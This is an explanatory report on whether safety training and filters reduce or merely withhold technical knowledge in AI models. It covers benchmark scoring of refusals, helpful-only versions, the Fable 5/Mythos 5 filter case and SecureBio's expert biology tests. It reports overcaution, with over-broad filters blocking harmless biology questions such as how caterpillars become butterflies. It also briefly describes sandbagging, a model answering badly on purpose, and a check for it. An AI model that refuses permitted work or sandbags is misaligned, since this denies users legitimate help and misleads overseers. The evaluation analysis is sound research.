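# Safety training and technical knowledge in AI models: do models that refuse more know less?

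## What the trade-off would be and how it could be measured

Safety training teaches an AI model to decline or redirect harmful requests, such as requests for help with a dangerous pathogen. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a great deal of biology and chemistry from the text they train on. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it is useful in medicine and industry but could also help someone who wants to cause harm. Developers would like a model that is expert in science and reliably refuses harmful requests, but it is not obvious that they can have both.

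One way to test whether refusals come at the expense of expertise is to give a cautious model a virology exam. If it does badly, it may not know the answers, it may have declined to give them, or a filter outside the model may have blocked them. Retained knowledge is what a model could answer correctly if it tried, while expressed knowledge is what a user gets from it after refusals and filters. An exam score can reflect either, depending on how the examiner runs the exam.

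### From raw text to a guarded product

A language model starts as a large network of random numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and papers, and adjusts the weights after every error. The model gets most of its knowledge of chemistry this way, so the text collection is the earliest point at which knowledge can go missing. In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes hazardous passages from the collection beforehand, so the model doesn't learn them in pretraining. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *The WMDP Benchmark* that further training can still teach the finished model the missing material.

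A pretrained model continues text, and post-training teaches it to behave like an assistant, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training is part of both stages and changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge of biology. It could therefore damage that knowledge or only teach the model when to refuse, and the two would look the same to a user.

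Some developers and researchers also use unlearning, which is additional training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a finished model.

The last case is external safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, distinguish refusal in the model's weights from refusal by a separate classifier, a small program that monitors the traffic and returns an uninformative reply when it detects a forbidden topic. Such a classifier doesn't change the weights, so any knowledge it blocks is still in the model.

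### From flat refusals to safe completions

The way models refuse has changed since 2025. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used to teach its models to judge a request and then either comply in full or decline. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that this rule works poorly for dual-use questions. They asked OpenAI's o3 model the same pyrotechnics question in two wordings. o3 answered the neutral wording in full technical detail and refused the more suspicious one in a single sentence, though both required the same facts, which o3 evidently had.

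OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a different rule. The supervised stage used three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless question, a "safe completion" that gives general guidance without operational detail, and, where even that would be too risky, a refusal with a reason and a pointer to something safer. In the reinforcement stage, one grader scores each answer for safety (*s*) and another for helpfulness (*h*), both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product *h* × *s*. A dangerous answer therefore earns nothing, however useful it is, and a safe but useless one earns almost nothing. The low reward for useless answers is new, because under the old rule a flat refusal was the right answer to a harmful request. OpenAI's summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, acknowledges that a model can be safe by refusing everything, and presents the helpfulness score as the remedy. *ALTSTEER*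 (2026) describes a growing line of research with the same aim, and adds a technique that keeps the refusal but fills it with explanation and alternatives.

Partial replies give users more of what the model knows, but they make that knowledge harder to measure. A reply that withholds one specific figure and explains the rest is neither a full answer nor a refusal, yet the examiner must score it as one or the other.

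### Three claims that sound alike

"Models that refuse more know less" can mean that safety training erases knowledge. If so, the model will fail an exam on hazardous biology even when it has no way to refuse.

Safety training or a filter can also leave a model's knowledge intact but stop the model from expressing it. Expressed knowledge then falls while retained knowledge stays the same, and the model will do well once testers find a fair way to get it to answer.

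The claim that stricter models know less can also be an observation about the models on the market. Perhaps developers with strict models happen to have smaller models, different training data, less money or older releases, and their models know less for those reasons. Strictness and lack of knowledge would then be correlated without either causing the other.

Safety training could erase knowledge or only teach a model to withhold it. Erasure would permanently deny the knowledge to honest virologists as well as to anyone who steals the weights, whereas a thief could still get all the knowledge a model merely withholds. For models that combine dangerous knowledge with dependable refusals, Bowen and colleagues conclude that a company may reasonably offer access through its own servers, with restrictions, but should not release the weights and should spend heavily on guarding them.

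### What a four-option test measures

Much of the evidence comes from one exam, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li and colleagues built it from four-option questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, for more than $200,000. Because a public test of hazardous facts would spread them, academics and technical consultants wrote questions about precursors of hazardous knowledge, components of it, and closely related topics. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

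Li and colleagues had one way to test whether the surrounding matter is a good stand-in for the sensitive material. Reviewers had removed 122 biosecurity questions from the exam because they were too sensitive to publish, and the team ran two models on that private set. The models were about as accurate on it as on the published questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy, at least for biology and those two models.

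A model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge that would make it useful to an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be harmless. WMDP tests only whether a model knows the facts, not whether it can put them together in the right order.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In the standard multiple-choice procedure, the examiner looks only at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and records the likeliest as the model's answer, so the model cannot refuse. The procedure therefore comes close to measuring retained knowledge, though only the kind that shows up as recognising a right answer. Outsiders can use it only where they can see the probabilities.

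Blind guessing on four options yields 25%, so the useful part of the scale starts there. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives

*k* = (score − 25%) / 75%.

Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions before Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method and 29.3% afterwards. By the formula, the share it knew fell from 54% to about 6%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although its score on the exam's introductory virology questions fell sharply. This is roughly the pattern that erasing the knowledge would produce. The formula is crude, because a model that can rule out two options will guess right more often than the formula assumes, but it guards against reading 29% as a sign that the model still knows about a third of the answers.

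A multiple-choice test cannot detect a loss of knowledge in a model that already scores no better than guessing. Bowen and colleagues measured 22% on WMDP's chemistry questions for Llama-3.2-1B, one of Meta's smallest models, so a study that found no drop in its score would not show that it had kept its knowledge of chemistry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, quotes Lennart Justen's observation that scores on WMDP's biology questions level off well short of 100%, which suggests errors in the questions or the answer key. Near that plateau, two models can also get the same score even though one knows more.

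### Two ways to score a refusal

Most exams let a model write its answer, and then it can decline. The examiner has to decide what a refusal is worth.

Counting a refusal as wrong produces the raw score. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, does this deliberately, so that every model is scored on the same number of questions and cannot raise its apparent accuracy by skipping the hard ones. That is sensible for a licensing exam. Leaving refusals out and computing accuracy on the remaining questions gives the refusal-corrected score. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for security testing, comes close to this: its examiners re-run any task that a model declines and do not count the refusal as a failure of ability. This was practical because they met only 6 refusals in 648 runs of the stages where refusals occurred at all. The choice of score hardly matters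 at that rate, but it would decide the result if a model refused 40 questions in 100.

To see why, let *r* be the share of questions the model refuses and *a* its accuracy on the ones it answers. The raw score is *a*(1 − *r*). Retained knowledge also depends on a number that the exam never produces, the accuracy *u* that the model would have reached on the refused questions:

retained knowledge = *a*(1 − *r*) + *u* × *r*.

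Nobody knows *u*, but it cannot be below 0 or above 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the range

*a*(1 − *r*) ≤ retained knowledge ≤ *a*(1 − *r*) + *r*.

The width of the range is exactly *r*, so every refused question widens it. Statisticians call such limits worst-case bounds. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits the economist Charles Manski with introducing them to the study of cause and effect in 1990. It reports that William Cochran used the idea in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but gave it up because the results were so conservative.

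Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| Invented model | Refused | Right | Wrong | Raw score | Refusal-corrected score | Range for retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 48 | 12 | 48% | 80% | 48% to 88% |
| Open | 0 | 65 | 35 | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The open model leads by 17 points on raw scores, while the strict model leads by 15 on refusal-corrected scores. Neither ranking is reliable, because the strict model could have scored anywhere from 48% to 88% if it had answered the 40 questions it refused, and the open model's 65% falls within that range. The two would tie if the strict model could have got 17 of those questions right, and the strict model knows more if it could have got at least 18, but we can't tell from the exam how many it could have got. If the questions have four options, blind guessing would get about 10 of the 40 right, which raises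 the lower end of the range to 58%, still below the open model's 65%.

The refusal-corrected score equals retained knowledge only if the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the others. There is little reason to expect this, because models refuse by topic, and the topics they refuse may be the most specialised on the exam. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, found that one grader declined a quarter of a set of items while another, given identical prompts, declined none. It concluded that the missing verdicts are not missing at random, and it reports worst-case bounds beside the estimate based only on answered items. How to treat refusals is still unsettled. In its simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals both as a cause of purely random gaps in the data,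 alongside network delays, and as gaps that depend on the question.

*u* could also err in either direction. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) works out how the share of all questions a model gets right changes as it refuses more, with its underlying accuracy held fixed. The share falls from the model's true accuracy when it refuses nothing to zero when it refuses everything. If the model refuses at random, the path is a straight line. If it refuses mainly the questions it would have got wrong, the path curves above that line, because it loses few correct answers at first. The paper is about models that decline because they are unsure. Safety refusals depend on the subject rather than the model's uncertainty, so the path could just as easily fall below the line.

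The value of *r* is also uncertain, because on large exams a second model usually decides which replies count as refusals, and these judges err both ways. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), the first judge wrongly flagged partial refusals, and refusals followed by general information, until the researchers rewrote its instructions. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the judge missed replies that declined by calling the matter unclear. Safe completions are also the sort of reply that judges miss as refusals. If a judge overlooks 10 of the strict model's 40 refusals and counts them as wrong answers, the refusal-corrected score drops from 80% to 69% and the top of the range from 88% to 78%.

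### Why developers test helpful-only versions

The direct way to shrink the range is to test a version of the model that hardly refuses. Developers call this a helpful-only model, and they make it by leaving out the training that teaches the model to decline or by undoing that training. Its *r* is close to zero, so its raw and refusal-corrected scores are nearly the same. Testing it also helps a developer estimate what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or getting past its refusals. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report results for both versions, and found in early 2025 that few did. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version trained to refuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it refused.

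Testing practice has since changed. In its system card (the public safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) reports testing several helpful-only snapshots, several snapshots with full safety training, and the final release candidate. The card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic used the helpful-only version to establish that the model's ability fell well short of running a campaign autonomously, and the fully trained version to establish that the model still refuses.

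*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined existing helpful-only models and found that some still refuse some of the harmful requests in a standard test, and that the extra training used to make them can cause unrelated misbehaviour. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so an earlier version without refusal training does not always exist, and the helpful-only model must then be built specially.

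Counting refusals would also miss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers badly. A model might do this, and the examiner would record an honest mistake. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 by having a model read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, including transcripts from the helpful-only snapshot. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* criticizes this check because it relies on a model stating in its visible reasoning that it is holding back.

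### Three study designs

The most common design compares models from many families, looking for a relationship between their refusal rates and knowledge scores. This requires only public access to the models. A single very strict and very knowledgeable model is enough to disprove the claim that strictness and knowledge can't go together, but the comparison can't show that strictness caused any difference in knowledge.

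Bowen and colleagues tested four 2024 models on WMDP's chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused, and on 39 open-ended requests that an automatic filter had classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10 to 15% of the unsafe requests, while OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with half. On the chemistry questions, o1 and GPT-4o scored 70 to 75%, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. The three stricter models scored lower on average than GPT-4o, as the trade-off predicts. But when only the two OpenAI models are compared, strictness seems to have no effect on knowledge. Four models are too few to support either conclusion.

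Adding more models would not fix this, because families differ in size, training data, budget and release date, and any of these can affect both refusal and knowledge. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) describes the extreme form, in which an association across a whole population reverses within each subgroup. The invented figures below show such a reversal. They assume that safety training lowers knowledge by one point for every ten points of refusal it adds, that each new generation gains four points of knowledge from better pretraining, and that family A has a far larger budget than family B.

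| Invented model | Refusal rate | Knowledge before safety training | Cost of safety training | Measured knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10% | 81 | 1 | 80 |
| A2 | 20% | 85 | 2 | 83 |
| A3 | 30% | 89 | 3 | 86 |
| B1 | 50% | 55 | 5 | 50 |
| B2 | 60% | 59 | 6 | 53 |
| B3 | 70% | 63 | 7 | 56 |

In a straight-line fit to all six models, knowledge falls by six points for every ten-point increase in refusal. Within each family, knowledge rises by three points for the same increase. The true effect is a loss of one point. Comparing models within a family removes the difference in budget but not the difference in release date, so that estimate is also misleading.

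Differences in test conditions add to the noise. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for three leading models of spring 2025 and found that none gave full details of how the testers had elicited the answers. They also show that the answer format alone can change how two models compare. On a virology exam, o1 and o3 tied at 59% when they had to choose one correct option, but o3 scored 44% and o1 35% when they had to choose every correct option.

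The second design measures one model before and after an intervention such as safety training. Size, data and date stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the intervention. This holds only if the two versions match closely in other respects. Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models, one closely matched and one not. The closely matched models shared their architecture, pretraining data and the rest of their post-training, and differed only in whether they had learned flat refusals or safe completions. On 620 prompts about biological risk, the two were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful, and 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, against 42.7% for o3. Safe completions can't explain all of that difference, because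 GPT-5 also had a different architecture, different data and more ability overall.

These experiments graded replies and did not test knowledge, so the half point means that more of what the model knew reached the user. A before-and-after study can distinguish erased knowledge from withheld knowledge only if it also includes an exam that the model cannot or does not refuse. Bowen and colleagues included such an exam when they compared Meta's Llama models with helpful-only versions, and found that refusals fell sharply while chemistry scores barely changed. For the model with 8 billion weights, refusals of the unsafe chemistry requests fell from 80% to 8%, while accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions went from 54% to 52%. For the Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion, refusals fell from 46% to 8% and accuracy stayed at 64%.

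That result counts against the idea that refusal and knowledge are bound together, but it only shows the effect of removing refusals. If Meta's safety training had already erased some chemistry knowledge, removing the refusals would not have restored it, and both versions would have had the same reduced score. Only a comparison with the model before safety training can rule that out. Studies of the safety tax, the loss of ordinary ability that safety training causes, make that comparison.

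The third design keeps the model fixed and changes the safeguards around it. Anthropic has released one such pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as two configurations of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is for a few trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. Because two such configurations share their weights, a gap between their scores on the same biology exam directly measures withholding and cannot be due to erasure. For the same reason, the comparison cannot measure what safety training did to those weights before either configuration existed.

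## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, lifting only the cybersecurity filters for them. It also planned to lift the biology and chemistry filters for a few life scientists.

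Anthropic's earlier filters covered a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. According to its launch announcement, Anthropic widened them because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research and because the models had become much better at real scientific work. For example, Mythos-class models could predict better than specialised protein models whether altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would still assemble. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two June models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but it was much less sure of this than with earlier models.

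### What happens to a flagged question

Anthropic describes the cybersecurity filter in the most detail. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a conversation. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which is a language model. Whether the system blocks the conversation depends on both results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), either a request or harmful output can trigger the biology classifiers.

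In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers the question immediately, and the user sees a notice about the switch. By default, developers who use the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, receive only a refusal with a category attached. They can resend the question to Opus 4.8 themselves or set up an automatic fallback in advance.

The filter can trigger late in long tasks. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Testers can also miss the switch to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer text. A tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus 4.8's work.

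### One exam, two scores

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, reports in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the filters caused a high rate of refusals through the API, especially on questions about biology and cybersecurity. The company therefore ran Fable with Opus 4.8 as its fallback and published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure.

The two sets of scores differ most strikingly on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice science questions that specialists can answer but most other people cannot. Fable scored 93.18% with the fallback on, ranking second, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th. Vals AI's overall index, a composite of economically useful work, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the refusals mainly affected four of the company's tests, including GPQA.

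The two scores are enough to estimate how many questions Fable refused. Suppose it was 93.18% accurate on the questions it did answer. Then

(1 − *r*) × 93.18% = 55.56%,

which gives a refused share *r* of 40.4%, or about 80 of the 198 questions. The assumption about accuracy turns out to matter little. The 37.6 points between the two scores are all questions that Opus 4.8 got right after a refusal, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the exam. It also answered at least the 55.56% that it got right, so it cannot have refused more than 44.4%.

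The higher score, 93.18%, is not a clean measure of Fable either, because about two in five of the correct answers came from Opus 4.8, a model with different weights.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, run without the filters, scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, averaged over five trials. Fable's raw score alone gives worst-case bounds of 56% and 96% on its retained knowledge, and the Mythos result puts it close to the top of that range. To reach 94.1% overall, the model must correctly answer roughly 95% of the questions that Fable refused. This is an estimate because Vals AI and Anthropic ran the exam separately and may have used different settings. Without the filters, the model got all but 5.9% of the questions right, so it can have declined very few on its own, and nearly all of Fable's refusals must have come from the filters.

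A model's science score can thus fall by 38 points while its knowledge stays the same, so Fable's 94th place was a very poor measure of its chemistry knowledge.

The comparison can't show the effects of refusal training, though, because Fable and Mythos both went through it. To detect any damage from that training, Anthropic would have to compare Mythos 5 with a version that had skipped it. Anthropic ran many of its biological risk tests on something close to that, an earlier helpful-only version. But according to a footnote in the system card, it did not directly compare that version with the final Mythos 5, and only expected their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar. That may well be right, but there are no published scores to check it against.

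### Where Fable matches Mythos

Anthropic says Fable performs about as well as Mythos where the classifiers aren't triggered, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they are. The system card gives scores for all three models on a few tests of software and computer use.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software fixes) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
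| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

Terminal-Bench is the only test with a real gap between Fable and Mythos, with Fable scoring 3.7 points lower. Safety refusals occurred in 20.9% of Fable's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those trials. Opus 4.8 scores only 5.3 points below Mythos on the whole test, so the switch should have lowered Fable's score by about one point if those trials had been typical. The 3.7-point gap implies that Fable lost nearly 18 points on them. The filters may have picked out the security tasks on which Mythos has its largest lead, or a model that takes over halfway may do worse than one that starts fresh. Some of the difference may also be chance, since the test has only 89 distinct tasks.

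In cybersecurity itself, the classifiers fired so consistently that Anthropic published no separate results for Fable and referred readers to those for Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 steps towards a working attack, compared with 10.75 for Mythos 5.

Anthropic gave no Fable scores for the life sciences either. At launch, however, Opus 4.8 answered most of Fable's biology and chemistry requests, so Opus 4.8's scores are a fair guide to the performance a biologist would have got from Fable.

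| Life-science test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| Structural biology, open-ended questions | 87.2% | 79.0% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Biological data problems that human experts could not solve | 46.1% | 40.0% |

On a virology exam with images, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 scored 56% and Opus 4.8 scored 47%, while human experts averaged 22%. A user who got Opus 4.8 in place of Mythos therefore lost between four and nine points of accuracy on these tests. A developer who had not set up the fallback got no answer from the API. GPQA does not show the loss from switching to Opus 4.8 because the exam is too easy to separate the strongest models. Anthropic considers it saturated and plans to stop reporting it.

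Outside testers found the same pattern, though their results were less clear-cut. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it completed itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, found that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, and counted those answers in Fable's score.

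### Caterpillars and mitochondria

Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about biology. But Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Complaints were loudest in July. Anthropic had withdrawn both models after a US export control order of June 12, and when Fable returned at the start of July, users posted screenshots of questions it would not answer. NDTV Profit (2026) collected several. Fable reportedly declined to explain how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. The physician Derya Unutmaz posted that it had balked when asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, called the safeguards "nonsense" and gave up on the model. Another user got a basic reply about mitochondria with a notice that the safeguards had flagged the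 message, were intentionally broad for now and might flag safe, routine work. The screenshots don't show how often this happened, but they are consistent with the refusal rate from Vals AI, and Anthropic did not dispute their substance.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It argued that helpful and harmful requests in biology often look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic parts of snake venom. A skilled attacker can present a dangerous project as ordinary research. Building a classifier that can tell the difference takes time, so Anthropic chose to release Fable with a crude filter and refine the filter later, rather than withhold the model from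 everyone, including programmers, for weeks or months.

Anthropic attributes the blocking of harmless topics such as caterpillars to the launch classifier's wide safety margin, a zone of requests that it blocks even though they are almost certainly harmless. The August update shrank that zone. Anthropic rewrote its rules for what is allowed and what is restricted, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks to another model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable. Virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to another model, which by then was Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

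Fable 5 could therefore get quite different scores on the same biology benchmark in June and in late August, even though its weights were the same. Testers who publish a score for a filtered model should give the date of the test as well as the model's name.

### The September and November pairs

Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that the two models have identical weights and that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the improved classifier now serves both Fable models, while research and development questions in the life sciences still go to an Opus model. The cybersecurity filters also became more permissive, and Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software. Professionals who need more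 can apply for Mythos 5.1 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic developed the program with the US government, and the first participants had enrolled by the release.

The filters had become a commercial problem by then. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to depend less on Claude, in part because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

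Most of Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5.1 come from runs with the safeguards on, which the company warns probably lowers them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals remained frequent on tasks close to biology or cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's score on the Vals AI index fell from 67.87% to 66.85% when Vals AI counted every task that had needed a fallback model as a failure.

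On another of its tests, SRE Bench, the score fell from 22.90% (60 of 262 tasks) to 10.69% (28 tasks) when the 195 tasks that needed a fallback model counted as failures. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled without help, or 42%, while fallback models solved only 32 of the other 195, or 16%. Some of the difference between those two rates comes from the fallback models being weaker, and some may come from the filters having caught harder tasks, but the scores alone don't separate the two effects. Leaving out the refused tasks would have raised the model's score from 22.90% to 42%.

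LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data, ran its own benchmarks on Fable 5.1. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the safeguards still blocked many harmless biology tasks, and that on most of the benchmarks the block usually came after the analysis had begun. In the median case of this kind, Fable 5.1 had already run four commands, and in 40% of these cases it had opened a data file of a type common in single-cell biology. LatchBio also found that Fable 5.1 avoided many reasoning errors that Opus 5 made, so switching to Opus 5 midway harmed the scientific work. It still recommended turning on the fallback, to avoid losing the work already done.

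In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 75.3%, on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. The filters evidently affect few of the test's tasks. Anthropic gives a score only for Mythos 5.2 on designing new proteins, which is within the restricted area.

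Fable 5.2 still sends flagged biology questions to Opus 5, even though Opus 5.5 is now available. In June, the fallback model was a few points less accurate than the model a biologist had chosen. Opus 5 scored 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science when Anthropic tested it for the September release. If that test is any guide to biology, by November the fallback model was solving fewer than half as many research tasks as the model the biologist had chosen.

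## SecureBio's expert biology tests, scored with and without refusals

Anthropic could distinguish a lack of knowledge from the effect of filtering because it controls both versions of its model. Outside testers usually get only the public version. They also need harder exams than GPQA to rank the strongest models. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, writes such exams in biology. In April 2026 it gave them to an unreleased OpenAI model with OpenAI's biology filter switched off.

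*SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio licenses its tests to several leading developers, assesses models for them before release, and supplies lists of dangerous topics for filtering pretraining data. It also has contracts with US and EU government bodies. These ties give SecureBio unusual access and an interest in developers relying on its tests. Three of its four main knowledge tests are not public, which helps keep the answers out of training data but also stops most outsiders from checking the questions.

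### Four tests of knowledge depth

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, many of them about experiments that have gone wrong. Some require the model to interpret an image. SecureBio focused it on virology methods with dual-use potential and left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers the routine methods that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work on a few groups of pathogens that experts considered especially open to misuse.

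On these three tests, a model reads four to ten statements and gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no others. Blind guessing succeeds about 7% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten, so these scores barely need the correction for guessing that WMDP needs. But a score of 50% can reflect much more knowledge than it seems to. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time gets the whole question right only 26% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. At 90% per statement, the figure is 53%.

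World Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions on advanced knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model writes its own answers, and a grader checks each one against a list of points it must contain and errors it must avoid.

Human experts do poorly on all four tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports average expert scores of 22.2% on VCT, 31.0% on HPCT and 32.5% on MBCT. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Novices with ordinary internet access averaged 5.1% on VCT, which suggests the answers are hard to look up.

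SecureBio often gave experts only the questions that matched their specialities, whereas models answer the whole test. If anything, this raises the experts' scores relative to the models'.

### GPT-5.5 with the filter off

From April 2 to April 9, 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It ran each knowledge test on the newer one at least ten times, at the highest reasoning setting.

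| Test | Human experts | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.2% | 52.0% | none |
| MBCT | 32.5% | 56.2% | none |
| HPCT | 31.0% | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| WCB | about 14% | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The checkpoint beat every expert on the first three tests. On WCB, one expert scored higher but had answered only two questions. Answering very few questions can put a human or a model at the top of a ranking.

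The model refused so few questions on the first three tests that its scores there closely reflect the knowledge it retained, at least the part this kind of exam can measure. OpenAI had switched off only the external filter, so the scores also show that a model can keep the refusals it learned in training and still answer expert questions. The same checkpoint often refused in conversation and on more practical tasks.

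### Higher scores on fewer questions

The 52.0% on VCT was the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that test. On the other three tests, some models scored higher than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on the questions they answered, but all of those models had refused a substantial part of the test.

On refusal-corrected scores, Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, beat the checkpoint on MBCT and HPCT, though it refused more than half of MBCT and more than 90% of HPCT. GPT-5.4 also beat the checkpoint on HPCT, though it refused 35% of the test. The refusal-corrected scores on WCB were 63.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 57.2% for GPT-5.4 and 56.2% for GPT-5.2, and each model refused about 16% of the test. SecureBio fades the points on its charts for models that refuse more than a quarter of a test, and adds a warning sign on HPCT for those that refuse more than 90%.

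Opus 4's HPCT score is almost useless as a measure of its knowledge. The July 2026 release of the test has 100 questions, and Opus 4 would have answered fewer than ten on a test of that size. If it answered eight and got six right, its refusal-corrected score would be 75%, but its retained knowledge could be anywhere from 6% to 98%. GPT-5.4's score is also hard to interpret. It scored above 64.7% on the questions it answered. If it had scored exactly 64.7%, its worst-case bounds would be 42% and 77%, and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint's score would fall well between them.

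The WCB results are more informative because the models refused much less. GPT-5.2 Pro answered 84% of the questions and got 63.2% of those right. Its overall score would be about 53% if it had missed every question it refused, and about 69% if it had got them all right. The table gives the same bounds for the other models, treating the GPT-5.5 checkpoint's 53.2% as a refusal-corrected score.

| Model | Refused | Score on answered questions | Range for retained knowledge |
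|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 63.2% | 53% to 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 57.2% | 48% to 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 56.2% | 47% to 63% |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | 4.9% | 53.2% | 51% to 55% |

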